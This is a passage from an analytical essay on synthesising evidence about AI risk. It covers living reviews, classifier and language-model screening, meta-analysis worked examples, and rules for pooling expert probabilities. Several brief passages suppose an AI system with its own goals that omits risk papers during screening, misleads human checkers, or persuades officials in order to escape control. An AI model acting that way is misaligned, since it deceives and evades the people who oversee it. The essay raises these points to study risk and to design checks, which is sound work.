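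| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Alignment methods, protection of model weights |

NIST's guidance supplied 203 mitigations and the UK report 170, together 45% of the total, so these two documents have a large effect on the shares. Only nine mitigations concern model alignment. That doesn't show that alignment is neglected, since the documents are mostly about what organisations should do and a framework can cover a whole research field in one line. Saeri and colleagues did not assess whether any of the mitigations work.

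The scan is good enough to support its main finding, which is that people use the same words for different things. All 13 documents mention risk management, for example, but they define it differently or not at all. Finding more documents would not make these 13 consistent. The evidence for apparent gaps is weaker. Only three documents propose protections against conflicts of interest, but a proper search might have found many more. The paper's conclusion calls the work a "rapid systematic evidence scan", which is too generous because the paper lists the lack of a systematic search among its limitations.

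### Living reviews and trained classifiers

Reviewers update a living review on a stated schedule or as new work appears, so they need a rule for when to stop. Song and colleagues planned monthly searches until April 2026. They would then consider stopping if the answer had become conclusive, if the topic no longer mattered to decisions, if a year had passed without new studies, or if funding had run out. The first three conditions look unlikely for AI risk in the near future, so a living review of it will probably continue until its funding runs out.

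Each update to a living review brings more abstracts to screen. *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that divided this screening between volunteers and a machine. The project, The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), is a living bibliography of research on existential and global catastrophic risks, including AI. The team searched Scopus with terms from an older bibliography, then added terms to catch known publications that the search had missed. Volunteers read titles and abstracts in random order on a website and marked each publication as relevant or irrelevant. By August 2018, 51 people had labelled 10,001 of the 12,635 publications.

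The volunteers often disagreed. Of the 5,961 publications with labels from at least two people, 1,722 were judged relevant by at least one person, but only 628 by two or more. The volunteers agreed more about AI than about the average topic. In medical reviews, where the question is usually clearer, volunteers tend to do well. *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID-19-related Cochrane Rapid Reviews* reports that volunteers wrongly rejected only four of 109 studies and finished three of four tasks within 48 hours. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a living review with more complicated rules, volunteers found 109 of 123 eligible studies. The reviewers attribute the missed studies partly to their own training module, which had only five practice records.

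Shackelford and colleagues used the labels to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort items into classes. They set aside a random 20% of the labelled publications that had abstracts for testing. They gave a neural network the first 200 words of each remaining abstract, along with its label. The network represented each word as a list of numbers based on its relationship to other words, and learned to turn those numbers into a probability that the publication was relevant. The team then had to choose how high the probability must be before the classifier flags a publication. That choice trades off two measures:

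recall = relevant publications flagged / all relevant publications

precision = relevant publications flagged / all publications flagged

They tried three thresholds and applied each to the 2,758 publications that nobody had read yet.

| Setting | Recall | Precision | Publications left to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 |

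At the first setting, people skip more than half the reading and miss about one relevant publication in 25. At the last setting, they skip 91% of the reading but miss half of the relevant publications. The test compared the classifier with human labels, so the recall figure doesn't account for publications that the volunteers misjudged.

TERRA's software searches Scopus every month and emails likely candidates to participants, but a publication enters the bibliography only after a person has assessed it. In a 2024 reprint, Shackelford and colleagues say that the bibliography is still maintained and recommend using it alongside bibliographies compiled by hand. That is sensible for AI risk in particular, because Scopus leaves out many books and nearly all forum posts.

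The Repository's team used a related kind of software, which keeps reordering the records as it learns from the reviewers' decisions. The team stopped with 9,343 records unread. A team that stops early can check its decision by reading a random sample of the unread records, but the sample has to be large. If 300 random records contained nothing relevant, the team could be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the unread records were relevant. That would still allow for up to about 93 missed documents, more than the 74 now in the Repository.

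### Language models as reviewers

Large language models need no labelled examples, because a reviewer can write the inclusion rules in ordinary language and ask the model to apply them. Nineteen peer-reviewed studies available by January 2025 compared generative AI tools with people doing the same review tasks, and some covered more than one task.

| Task | Studies | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for studies | 3 | Missed 68% to 96% of relevant studies |
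| Screening titles and abstracts | 7 | 8% to 71% of decisions wrong, median 34% |
| Screening abstracts and full texts together | 2 | 1% to 21% of decisions wrong |
| Extracting data | 5 | 4% to 31% of items wrong |
| Assessing risk of bias | 3 | 10% to 56% of judgements wrong |

The screening figures are hard to interpret because they combine wrong exclusions with wrong inclusions. If 20 of 1,000 records are relevant, a useless tool that rejects every record is wrong about only 2% of them. Reviewers mostly care about recall, since they can discard a wrongly included paper later but will never see one the tool rejected.

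Most of the 19 studies also had weaknesses that could make the tools look better than they are. Many tested a tool on a single review or a sample chosen for convenience, and some researchers already knew the right answers or adjusted their instructions until the results improved. But the models tested are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, though these studies can't show how many fewer.

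Song and colleagues report more favourable results for living reviews. Nine studies of AI or semi-automated tools had a mean recall of 96%, though they used the midpoint where a study reported a range. Precision ranged from 0.2% to 100%. At 0.2%, a reviewer reads 500 flagged records for every relevant one. Many of these tools are older classifiers or have a person checking their output, so the figures don't contradict the poor results for language models. Harasgama and colleagues found no study that compared older machine-learning tools with language models. Only nine of the 222 articles they reviewed reported effects on time or workload, even though saving time is the main reason to use these tools.

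Saeri and colleagues tried language models in their scan of AI risk mitigations and found that the models sometimes invented mitigations, merged separate ones or left some out, so people did the extraction. The models were more helpful for suggesting categories, because a person reviewed every suggestion. In *Rapid Reviews*, Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer-Streit (2026) similarly advise medical reviewers that they may use such tools to support manual work but should verify the output.

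A review of AI risk may use a company's model to screen papers about the dangers of that company's models. Training could make the model lenient towards its developer, or reluctant to handle papers about biological weapons. An AI system that pursued its own goals, a risk many of these papers discuss, would have a reason to leave them out. None of the studies above tested for these problems. In practice, it seems more likely that one model would repeat the same mistake on every record, whereas 51 volunteers make different mistakes. If the model reads "loss of control" as an engineering term, the review could miss a whole topic.

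A team could give the same records to models from competing developers and compare which ones each model rejects. It could also add papers that criticise each developer and check which of them pass the screening. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, so people would still need to read a large random sample of the rejected records.

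### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that want a faster answer can appoint experts to write one. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content.

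The writers choose their sources from their knowledge of the field. They cite preprints and company reports as well as journal articles, and they mark references from AI companies with an asterisk to warn readers of a possible conflict of interest. They don't publish a search string or a list of the documents they rejected, so a second team of experts couldn't repeat the assessment to see where the results differed.

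The writers record disagreement in prose. On loss of control, the 2025 edition says that some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity. A reader can't tell whether the experts split evenly or 90 to 10. A Delphi panel of the same people would have produced the numbers but taken more of their time.

Even this process was too slow to keep up with AI development. Writing finished on 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models on difficult problems in programming, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and Bengio had to add a note about it before publication. The team has since issued two short updates, one in October 2025 on capabilities and their implications for risk and one in November on technical safeguards, followed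 by the second full edition in February 2026.

An official who needs to know what has changed in the past six months will find these updates more useful than a systematic review whose search is two years old. But they are weaker evidence that nobody has studied a risk, because that claim depends on where people looked, which only a documented search records.

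## Meta-analysis: when results can be pooled and when they cannot

When studies report numbers, a reviewer can pool them and give more weight to the more precise ones, whereas a count of documents gives a survey of 3,000 researchers the same weight as a survey of 30. But any set of numbers with standard errors can be pooled, even if the average is meaningless. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, therefore begins with a section headed "Do not start here!", which directs reviewers back to their question, their inclusion rules and the risk of bias in their studies.

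### A worked example

Suppose three surveys ask AI experts how likely a catastrophe is. The means and standard errors are invented, and the weights are calculated from them.

| Survey | Mean answer | Standard error | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1 point | 76% | 37% |
| B | 10% | 2 points | 19% | 35% |
| C | 25% | 4 points | 5% | 28% |

A survey's standard error is roughly how far its mean is likely to be from the mean of the population it sampled. It equals the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of respondents. If the answers are equally spread out in all three surveys, survey A has 16 times as many respondents as survey C.

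Inverse-variance weighting gives each survey a weight *w* of one divided by its squared standard error. That makes the weights 1, 0.25 and 0.0625. If *y* is a survey's mean, then:

pooled mean = Σwy / Σw = (5 + 2.5 + 1.5625) / 1.3125 = 6.9%

The pooled mean has a standard error of 1/√Σw, or 0.87 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.2% to 8.6%. This is a fixed-effect meta-analysis, and the usual reading of its interval assumes that all the surveys estimate the same number and differ only by chance. That assumption looks doubtful here because the interval contains none of the three survey means.

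The statistic Q measures how far the surveys are from agreeing:

Q = Σw(y − pooled mean)² = 26.5

If chance were the only source of difference, Q would average *k* − 1, where *k* is the number of surveys. That is 2 in this case, and a value as high as 26.5 would turn up about twice in a million tries. I² converts Q into the share of the variation that sampling error doesn't explain:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = 24.5 / 26.5 = 92%

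Deeks and colleagues' rough guide classes an I² of 75% to 100% as considerable heterogeneity, but they warn against relying on such thresholds. One reason is that I² depends on the size of the studies. If each survey kept the same mean but had a sixteenth as many respondents, the standard errors would be four times as large, Q would fall to 1.7 and I² would be zero (reviewers set negative values to zero). The experts would disagree just as much, but the surveys would be too small to detect it.

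Tau-squared (τ²) measures the disagreement in the survey's own units. *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis* gives the standard formula, which comes from DerSimonian and Laird:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw) = 24.5 / 0.5 = 49

Its square root, τ, is 7 points. This is the estimated standard deviation of the means the surveys would have found with unlimited respondents.

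A random-effects meta-analysis allows these underlying means to differ and assumes that they follow a distribution, usually a normal one. It adds τ² to each survey's squared standard error before calculating the weights:

random-effects weight = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

Since 49 is much larger than 1, 4 or 16, the three weights become similar. The pooled mean rises to 12.4%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 21%.

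Even that interval is probably too narrow. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a 2026 tutorial, warns that the DerSimonian-Laird method tends to underestimate τ² when there are fewer than about ten studies. It recommends the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method, which allows for uncertainty about τ². For the three surveys, this method gives an interval from −13% to 37%. A probability can't be negative, so the result mainly shows that three surveys are too few to estimate well how much such surveys vary. Deeks and colleagues note that this method can make intervals too wide when there are few studies. An analyst could avoid negative values by pooling log odds, but that wouldn't make up for having so few surveys.

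### What the pooled figures mean

*A basic introduction to fixed-effect and random-effects models for meta-analysis* (2010) stresses that the two models make different assumptions, even though their formulas look alike. The fixed-effect estimate of 6.9% is a precision-weighted average of these three surveys, with about three-quarters of the weight on survey A. The random-effects estimate of 12.4% is for the centre of a distribution of survey results, treating the three surveys as draws from a large collection of possible ones. The interval from 4% to 21% describes uncertainty about that centre, not the range in which 95% of surveys or experts would answer.

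Nor is either figure the probability of catastrophe, because the data consist entirely of beliefs. The error in a survey's estimate has two parts:

survey mean − true probability = (survey mean − mean belief of all experts) + (mean belief of all experts − true probability)

Here "true probability" means the probability that the best possible reading of the evidence would support. Recruiting more respondents shrinks only the sampling error in the first bracket. If every AI expert in the world answered the survey, its sampling error would be zero, but they could all still be wrong. Standard errors, confidence intervals and I² contain no information about the second bracket.

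More respondents can make a pooled result look more certain for no good reason. If survey A recruits four times as many people and still gets a mean of 5%, its standard error falls to half a point and the fixed-effect result drops from 6.9% to 5.6%, even though neither the risk nor anyone's knowledge of AI has changed.

In medicine the second bracket is less of a problem, because a trial measures what happened to patients. Trials can be biased, but counting deaths in more patients still brings the estimate closer to the drug's effect on deaths. AI experts, by contrast, have no track record of predicting AGI, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes.

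### Three conditions for pooling

A pooled average is useful only if the studies measure the same quantity, their samples are independent, and each study's sampling error is known. Statisticians can relax some of these conditions if they model the problem explicitly, but surveys of AI experts often violate all three.

Surveys cover different outcomes. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100. In a 2021 survey, 44 people working on long-term AI risk gave a median of 30% for a future drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted. Humanity could survive that second outcome, so averaging the two figures would not give the probability of any specific outcome. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or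 permanent disempowerment. It reports a mean estimate of 14.4% from AI researchers in 2023, but that estimate covers the next 100 years, which extends past 2100. In other surveys, respondents give a probability assuming that somebody builds human-level AI.

Small changes in wording also matter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a survey that asked some questions about machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical person, and others about the full automation of labour. The median dates for the two differed by more than 69 years. A random-effects model would treat that gap as random variation between surveys, even though the difference in wording explains it.

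Estimates from different studies are not independent, for two reasons. First, successive surveys of AI researchers recruit from the same few conferences, so some people may answer more than once. Suppose two equally large surveys each have a standard error of 2 points, and half of the respondents took part in both and gave the same answers. The standard formula, which assumes independence, gives their average a standard error of 1.4 points, but the correct figure is 1.7. Second, respondents see earlier estimates. The organisers of the 2022 tournament gave participants earlier expert estimates as background, so its results partly repeat those of older surveys even where no respondent took part in both.

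The third condition fails because the usual formula for the standard error assumes random sampling, and most of these samples are convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to reach and willing to answer. For example, a researcher might email 4,000 experts and get 400 replies, with a mean of 15% and a standard error of 1 point. If the 3,600 who didn't reply would have averaged 5%, the mean for the whole group would be 6%, and the survey would be off by nine standard errors. Field's survey had a reply rate of about 10%, so this is a realistic worry, although nobody knows the size or direction of its bias.

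Random-effects models can make this worse. Deeks and colleagues explain that these models give small studies relatively more weight, so if small studies are more biased, the pooled result is too. In the worked example, survey C's weight rises from 5% to 28%. Some of the smallest surveys of AI risk are of people who work on preventing it. One surveyed 59 attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, whose mean estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 34%. Pooling such surveys with large surveys of AI researchers would give a few dozen very worried people a large influence on the result.

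*A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* (2026) offers an argument for pooling anyway, which is that reviewers who refuse to pool still have to make sense of conflicting studies, and doing so in words may be more subjective. That is a good reason to pool varied drug trials, where the average effect of a class of drugs can be worth knowing. Deeks and colleagues similarly say that apples and oranges can be combined if the question is about fruit. The wider question is much less clear for surveys about extinction, disempowerment and disappointing futures. A table of each survey's exact wording, deadline, sample and reply rate would be more useful than an average of their results.

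### Attempts to combine forecasts

People have still combined AI forecasts. In 2023 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, reviewed influential forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive. It separated forecasts produced by explicit models from those based on judgement, such as prediction markets and the views of prominent individuals. Staff members then rated how much they trusted each forecast, and Epoch AI used those ratings as weights to average the forecasts.

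Epoch AI's weighted combination of forecasts doesn't meet the conditions for a meta-analysis. The forecasts define the event differently, and an explicit model or one person's opinion has no sampling error from which to calculate a weight. A reader commenting on *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence*, the forum version of the review, wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were, because a forecasting platform's estimate presumably draws on the others. Epoch AI says its weights are subjective and don't necessarily reflect its staff's overall views on timelines. The result is best read as a summary of which forecasts a small group of informed people found credible.

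In a forum comment, Atkinson added a new forecast and pooled the set again. He fitted a smooth curve to each forecast and combined the curves with a different rule, the geometric mean of odds. He got a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, which he describes as fairly similar to the earlier result. The choice of rule therefore made little difference in this case, but both calculations used mostly the same forecasts, so their similarity is not evidence that the forecasts are right.

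Combined estimates of risk are less consistent. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post about existential risk, found that some aggregate forecasts differed by more than a factor of ten, and that in one case forecasters gave a higher probability to an outcome than to a broader outcome that included it, which is logically inconsistent. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* lists individual estimates without pooling them and warns readers that the definitions, time horizons and conditions vary, which a single number would hide.

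### Where meta-analysis works

Experiments on present AI systems suit meta-analysis much better. Researchers can assign people to conditions, measure what they do and calculate a sampling error. The studies use different scales, so analysts convert each result to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve and *g* is 0.5, the average person in the higher-scoring group scores above about 69% of the other group.

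In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) asked whether language models persuade people better than humans do. They searched five databases up to May 2025, screened 112 records and kept seven studies with 17,422 participants. The studies compared messages or conversations written by a model with ones written by a person, and measured outcomes such as attitudes or compliance. The average difference was almost exactly zero, but the studies' results varied a good deal.

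Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the topic, or the use of a conversation rather than a single message explained the variation between studies. None made a significant difference when tested separately. Together they explained 82% of the variation, but the combined analysis fitted six numbers to only 12 results. It also implies that GPT-3 models are more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn of overfitting, where an analysis matches the quirks of its data instead of a real pattern.

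Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, gave a similar question to a system of language-model agents that performs the whole meta-analysis. The system found a small but statistically significant advantage for the language models. The two analyses had only five studies in common. The system missed one study, couldn't obtain the text of another, and added three. Of the three additions, one appeared after the human search, one was a preprint from a site that the human reviewers hadn't searched, and one was included by mistake, since it measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them.

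Taherinezhad and colleagues consider the two results similar because they differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance taken from earlier work on reanalyses. But 0.20 is larger than either effect. A reader of the first analysis would conclude that models and people are equally persuasive, while a reader of the second would conclude that models are better. The system's question also allowed comparisons with any message not written by a language model, which may be easier to beat than a human persuader.

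Both averages are somewhat dated. The seven studies in the human analysis used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments in which randomly chosen laypeople shifted attitudes by 4.7 percentage points and AI shifted them by 8.2 points more (95% interval 6.7 to 9.7). The researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information, the strategy that earlier work had found most effective. For a question about current models, this one result is probably a better guide than a pooled average of older ones, though it doesn't refute that average.

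The largest body of evidence concerns people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared people using AI with people working alone (augmentation) and with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (synergy). People using AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

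Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using agents that search for, screen and extract data from new studies on a schedule. They found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies.

| Analysis | Comparison | Effect sizes | Pooled *g* (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hölbling and colleagues | Language model against human persuader | 12 | 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) | 76% |
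| Taherinezhad and colleagues | Language model against human or other control message | 20 | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.23) | 88% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Human with AI against human alone | 370 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 94% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Human with AI against the better of the two | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 98% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Human with AI against human alone | 1,955 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | 93% |
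| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Human with AI against the better of the two | 171 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) | 94% |

Many of these effect sizes come from the same experiment as others, so they are not independent. Vaccaro and colleagues corrected for this with a three-level model, which separates variation within experiments from variation between them. A similar correction is hard to make for expert surveys because nobody knows which experts answered which surveys.

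Heterogeneity is high throughout, but some of it in the 2024 analysis is related to whether the person or the AI was better alone. Combining people with AI produced a gain over the better of the two (*g* = 0.46) when the person was better, and a loss (*g* = −0.54) when the AI was better. One experiment in the collection found both effects. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and people with AI were 69% accurate. On bird photographs, the AI again scored 73%, people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

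The synergy figures may be slightly too negative because they compare the combination with the better of two measured scores, and the higher score is more likely to have been inflated by chance. The 2026 figures need extra caution because only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a test of the AI alone, and the authors checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

### From measured effects to catastrophe

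These experiments bear on some of the steps in arguments about catastrophic risk, such as whether an AI system could talk its way out of human control. But the persuasion studies mostly measured what paid online participants, largely American, thought after a message or a short conversation. In the feared scenario, an AI system would have to change the behaviour of engineers or officials who have reason to be suspicious, for long enough to gain power that nobody can take back. None of the pooled studies tested those steps. A catastrophe would also depend on what the most capable system could do to the most useful target, and an average over several years of models and thousands of ordinary participants is a poor guide to that.

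The results on people working with AI matter for plans that rely on a human to check an AI system's actions. They are good evidence that adding a person doesn't always improve decisions, especially when the AI is better at the task. However, the experiments measured average performance on tasks such as classifying images. A human checker who lowered average accuracy might still be worth having if they stopped one disastrous action in ten thousand. Also, most of the AI systems in these experiments made mistakes without trying to deceive anyone, whereas safety researchers worry most about systems that would try to hide what they were doing.

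More experiments could fill some of these gaps, for instance by testing whether people notice when an AI system deliberately misleads them. But statistics can't extend the results to very different systems. Deeks and colleagues point out that even a prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects to expect in a new study, applies only to studies similar to those already pooled. A study of an AI system far more capable than any in the experiments would not be similar, so somebody has to judge how far the results carry over.

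## Turning many experts' probabilities into one number

Suppose five experts estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and they answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. Real experts disagree at least as widely. Common rules for combining these answers into one figure give results from about 1% to 21%, so a reader who sees only the pooled figure needs to know which rule produced it.

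### Four rules and one panel

The arithmetic mean adds up the probabilities and divides by the number of experts, *n*:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = 106.1% / 5 = 21.2%

The median is the middle answer when the analyst puts them in order, which here is 5%.

The geometric mean of odds uses odds in place of probabilities. The odds of an event are *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% becomes 0.25. The analyst multiplies the experts' odds, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability:

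pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) = 0.0556

pooled probability = 0.0556 / 1.0556 = 5.3%

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

Extremising pushes a pooled estimate away from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With an exponent of 1.5, the odds of 0.0556 become 0.0131, a probability of 1.3%.

The rules also react differently when one expert changes their mind.

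| Rule | Original panel | Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | Highest answer rises from 80% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 21.2% | 21.2% | 25.0% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.3% | 2.2% | 9.6% |
| The same, extremised (1.5) | 1.3% | 0.3% | 3.3% |

The lowest answer barely affects the arithmetic mean, but a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other experts say.

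### What each rule assumes about the experts

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post defending the arithmetic mean, describes the case where the mean works best. One of five experts is right, the others add nothing, and nobody knows which one to trust. Each expert then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so the correct probability is the mean of the five.

The post also shows that arithmetic means stay consistent across related questions. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The arithmetic mean gives each outcome one-third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, which adds up to only about 97%. An analyst can rescale the figures to 100%, but then the result for one outcome depends on whether the experts were also asked about the others.

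Defenders of the geometric mean of odds like its sensitivity to small probabilities. An expert who says 0.001% instead of 0.1% may know something important, but the difference barely changes the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds is also externally Bayesian, which means that if the experts agree on how strongly a new finding bears on the question, they get the same result whether they update before or after pooling their estimates. But both arguments depend on the experts deserving equal trust. A careless 0.001% counts as much as a well-founded one, and a finding that one expert predicted and another didn't should change how much weight each of them gets.

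The median suits a panel whose extreme answers are probably mistakes, but it discards useful information if those answers come from the best-informed people.

Extremising assumes that experts have different evidence, so that together they know more than any one of them. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence and each come down to 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against, which combines to 9 to 1, so the pooled estimate should be 10%, lower than either expert's. If both had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined evidence would be 9 to 1 in favour and the pooled estimate should be 50%.

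Extremising should therefore move the estimate away from the experts' starting probability, which need not be 50%. This matters a great deal for AI catastrophe because experts disagree about the starting point. If the invented panel had started from 0.1%, extremising away from that figure with the same exponent would give 29% instead of 1.3%. If the experts have all read the same papers, there is little reason to extremise.

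### Tests on resolved questions

Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, compared rules for combining forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions answered by about 1,300 forecasters. The geometric mean of odds did better than both the arithmetic mean and the median. An extremised version, which moves the combined probability further from 50%, did better still.

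Results from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, are similar. The table covers 847 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

| Rule | Brier score, equal weights | Brier score, more weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
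| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| The same, extremised (2.5) | 0.131 | 0.115 |

Giving recent forecasts more weight improved scores about twice as much as switching from the worst rule to the best. On a different score that punishes confident mistakes more heavily, extremising with an exponent of 2.5 did worse than not extremising. An exponent of 1.5 later did better on recent questions, but it was chosen after 2.5 had failed. The right exponent also changes over time. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so an exponent fitted to the early questions would have made later forecasts too extreme.

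These tests are modest evidence for the geometric mean of odds, at least when forecasters have thought carefully and get regular feedback. They are weaker evidence for how to combine forecasts of AI catastrophe. When every answer lies between 10% and 90%, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by no more than three percentage points. The two means differ greatly only when answers span several orders of magnitude, as they do for extinction, where no outcome will show which rule was better.

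### Weighting experts by their record

Some analysts would give better judges more weight. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert first answers a set of seed questions whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below the low value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the high value.

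The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match those percentages at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. The analyst then calculates:

weight = calibration score × information score (or zero if calibration is below a cut-off)

pooled distribution = Σ(weight × expert's distribution) / Σ(weight)

Poor calibration can greatly reduce an expert's weight. Suppose two experts each answer 20 seed questions. The first has 2, 8, 8 and 2 true answers in the four ranges, close to the ideal of 1, 9, 9 and 1, and gets a calibration score of 0.62. The second is overconfident, with 5 in each range, and scores 0.00014. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets more than 4,000 times the weight of the second.

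Researchers have tested the model by using some seed questions to set the experts' weights and others to score the pooled answers. In these tests, performance weights mostly do better than equal weights, though by less than when the same questions are used for both.

For AI, an analyst could use seed questions about next year's benchmark scores or spending on chips. These would identify experts who are badly overconfident about everything. But an expert could predict benchmark scores well and still know little about whether people will be able to control a system much more capable than themselves.

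On its long-range questions, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked forecasters to predict one another's answers as well as the outcome, and rewarded those who predicted the other participants best. In an account written with the organisers, Hadshar reports that the AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, but only 0.24% among the five experts in the top fifth on this measure. Weighting by this score would have cut the experts' figure sharply. Nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting their peers are also good at predicting outcomes decades away. The tournament's superforecasters, generalists chosen for their record of accurate predictions, scored higher than the experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small group and often discuss forecasts with each other.

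### The "Dissolving AI Risk" estimate

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of average. The essay was a 2022 entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 15% and offered prizes for arguments that would change that estimate. The essay's best estimate of the risk was 1.6%.

The author surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people often discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the path to catastrophe into steps. Respondents assumed that somebody had invented AGI and estimated the probability of each step given that the earlier ones had happened. The averages are geometric means of odds.

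| Step | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI receives inputs that let it do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
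| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **All six steps multiplied** | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| **Overall risk, asked directly** | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The author then ran a simulation, using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied to why humans have found no alien civilisations. Each run picked one respondent's answer to each step at random and multiplied the six answers. About half of the 5,000 results were below 3%.

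The results were this low because a high answer can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a final answer of 100% can't raise that product. But about one run in 20 gave a risk of 50% or more. Across all the runs, the geometric mean of odds was 1.6% and the arithmetic mean was 9.7%.

The essay presents the runs as worlds we might be living in. On that reading, 1.6% can't be the probability to act on. If one world in 20 has a risk of at least 50%, the overall probability is at least 2.5%, even with no risk in the others.

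A simpler case shows the same thing. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two bridges you cross. One has a 1% chance of collapsing under you and the other has a 49% chance, so your overall chance of a collapse is 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, which is too low, and an insurer who based premiums on it would lose money on average.

### Combining people and averaging over worlds

The dispute about the 1.6% runs together two different operations. One is combining several people's estimates. Here the analyst has a real choice, because the best rule depends on what the people know, how much of it they share and how often they make mistakes. The other is averaging over one person's uncertainty. If you aren't sure which world you live in, probability theory gives you no choice:

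P(catastrophe) = Σ P(world) × P(catastrophe in that world)

This is an arithmetic mean, weighted by how likely you think each world is. An analyst could consistently use the geometric mean of odds to combine the respondents' estimates, and then the arithmetic mean to average over any remaining uncertainty. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* does roughly the reverse. It turns the respondents' answers into possible worlds, then averages those worlds using the geometric mean of odds, as if each world were a respondent's estimate.

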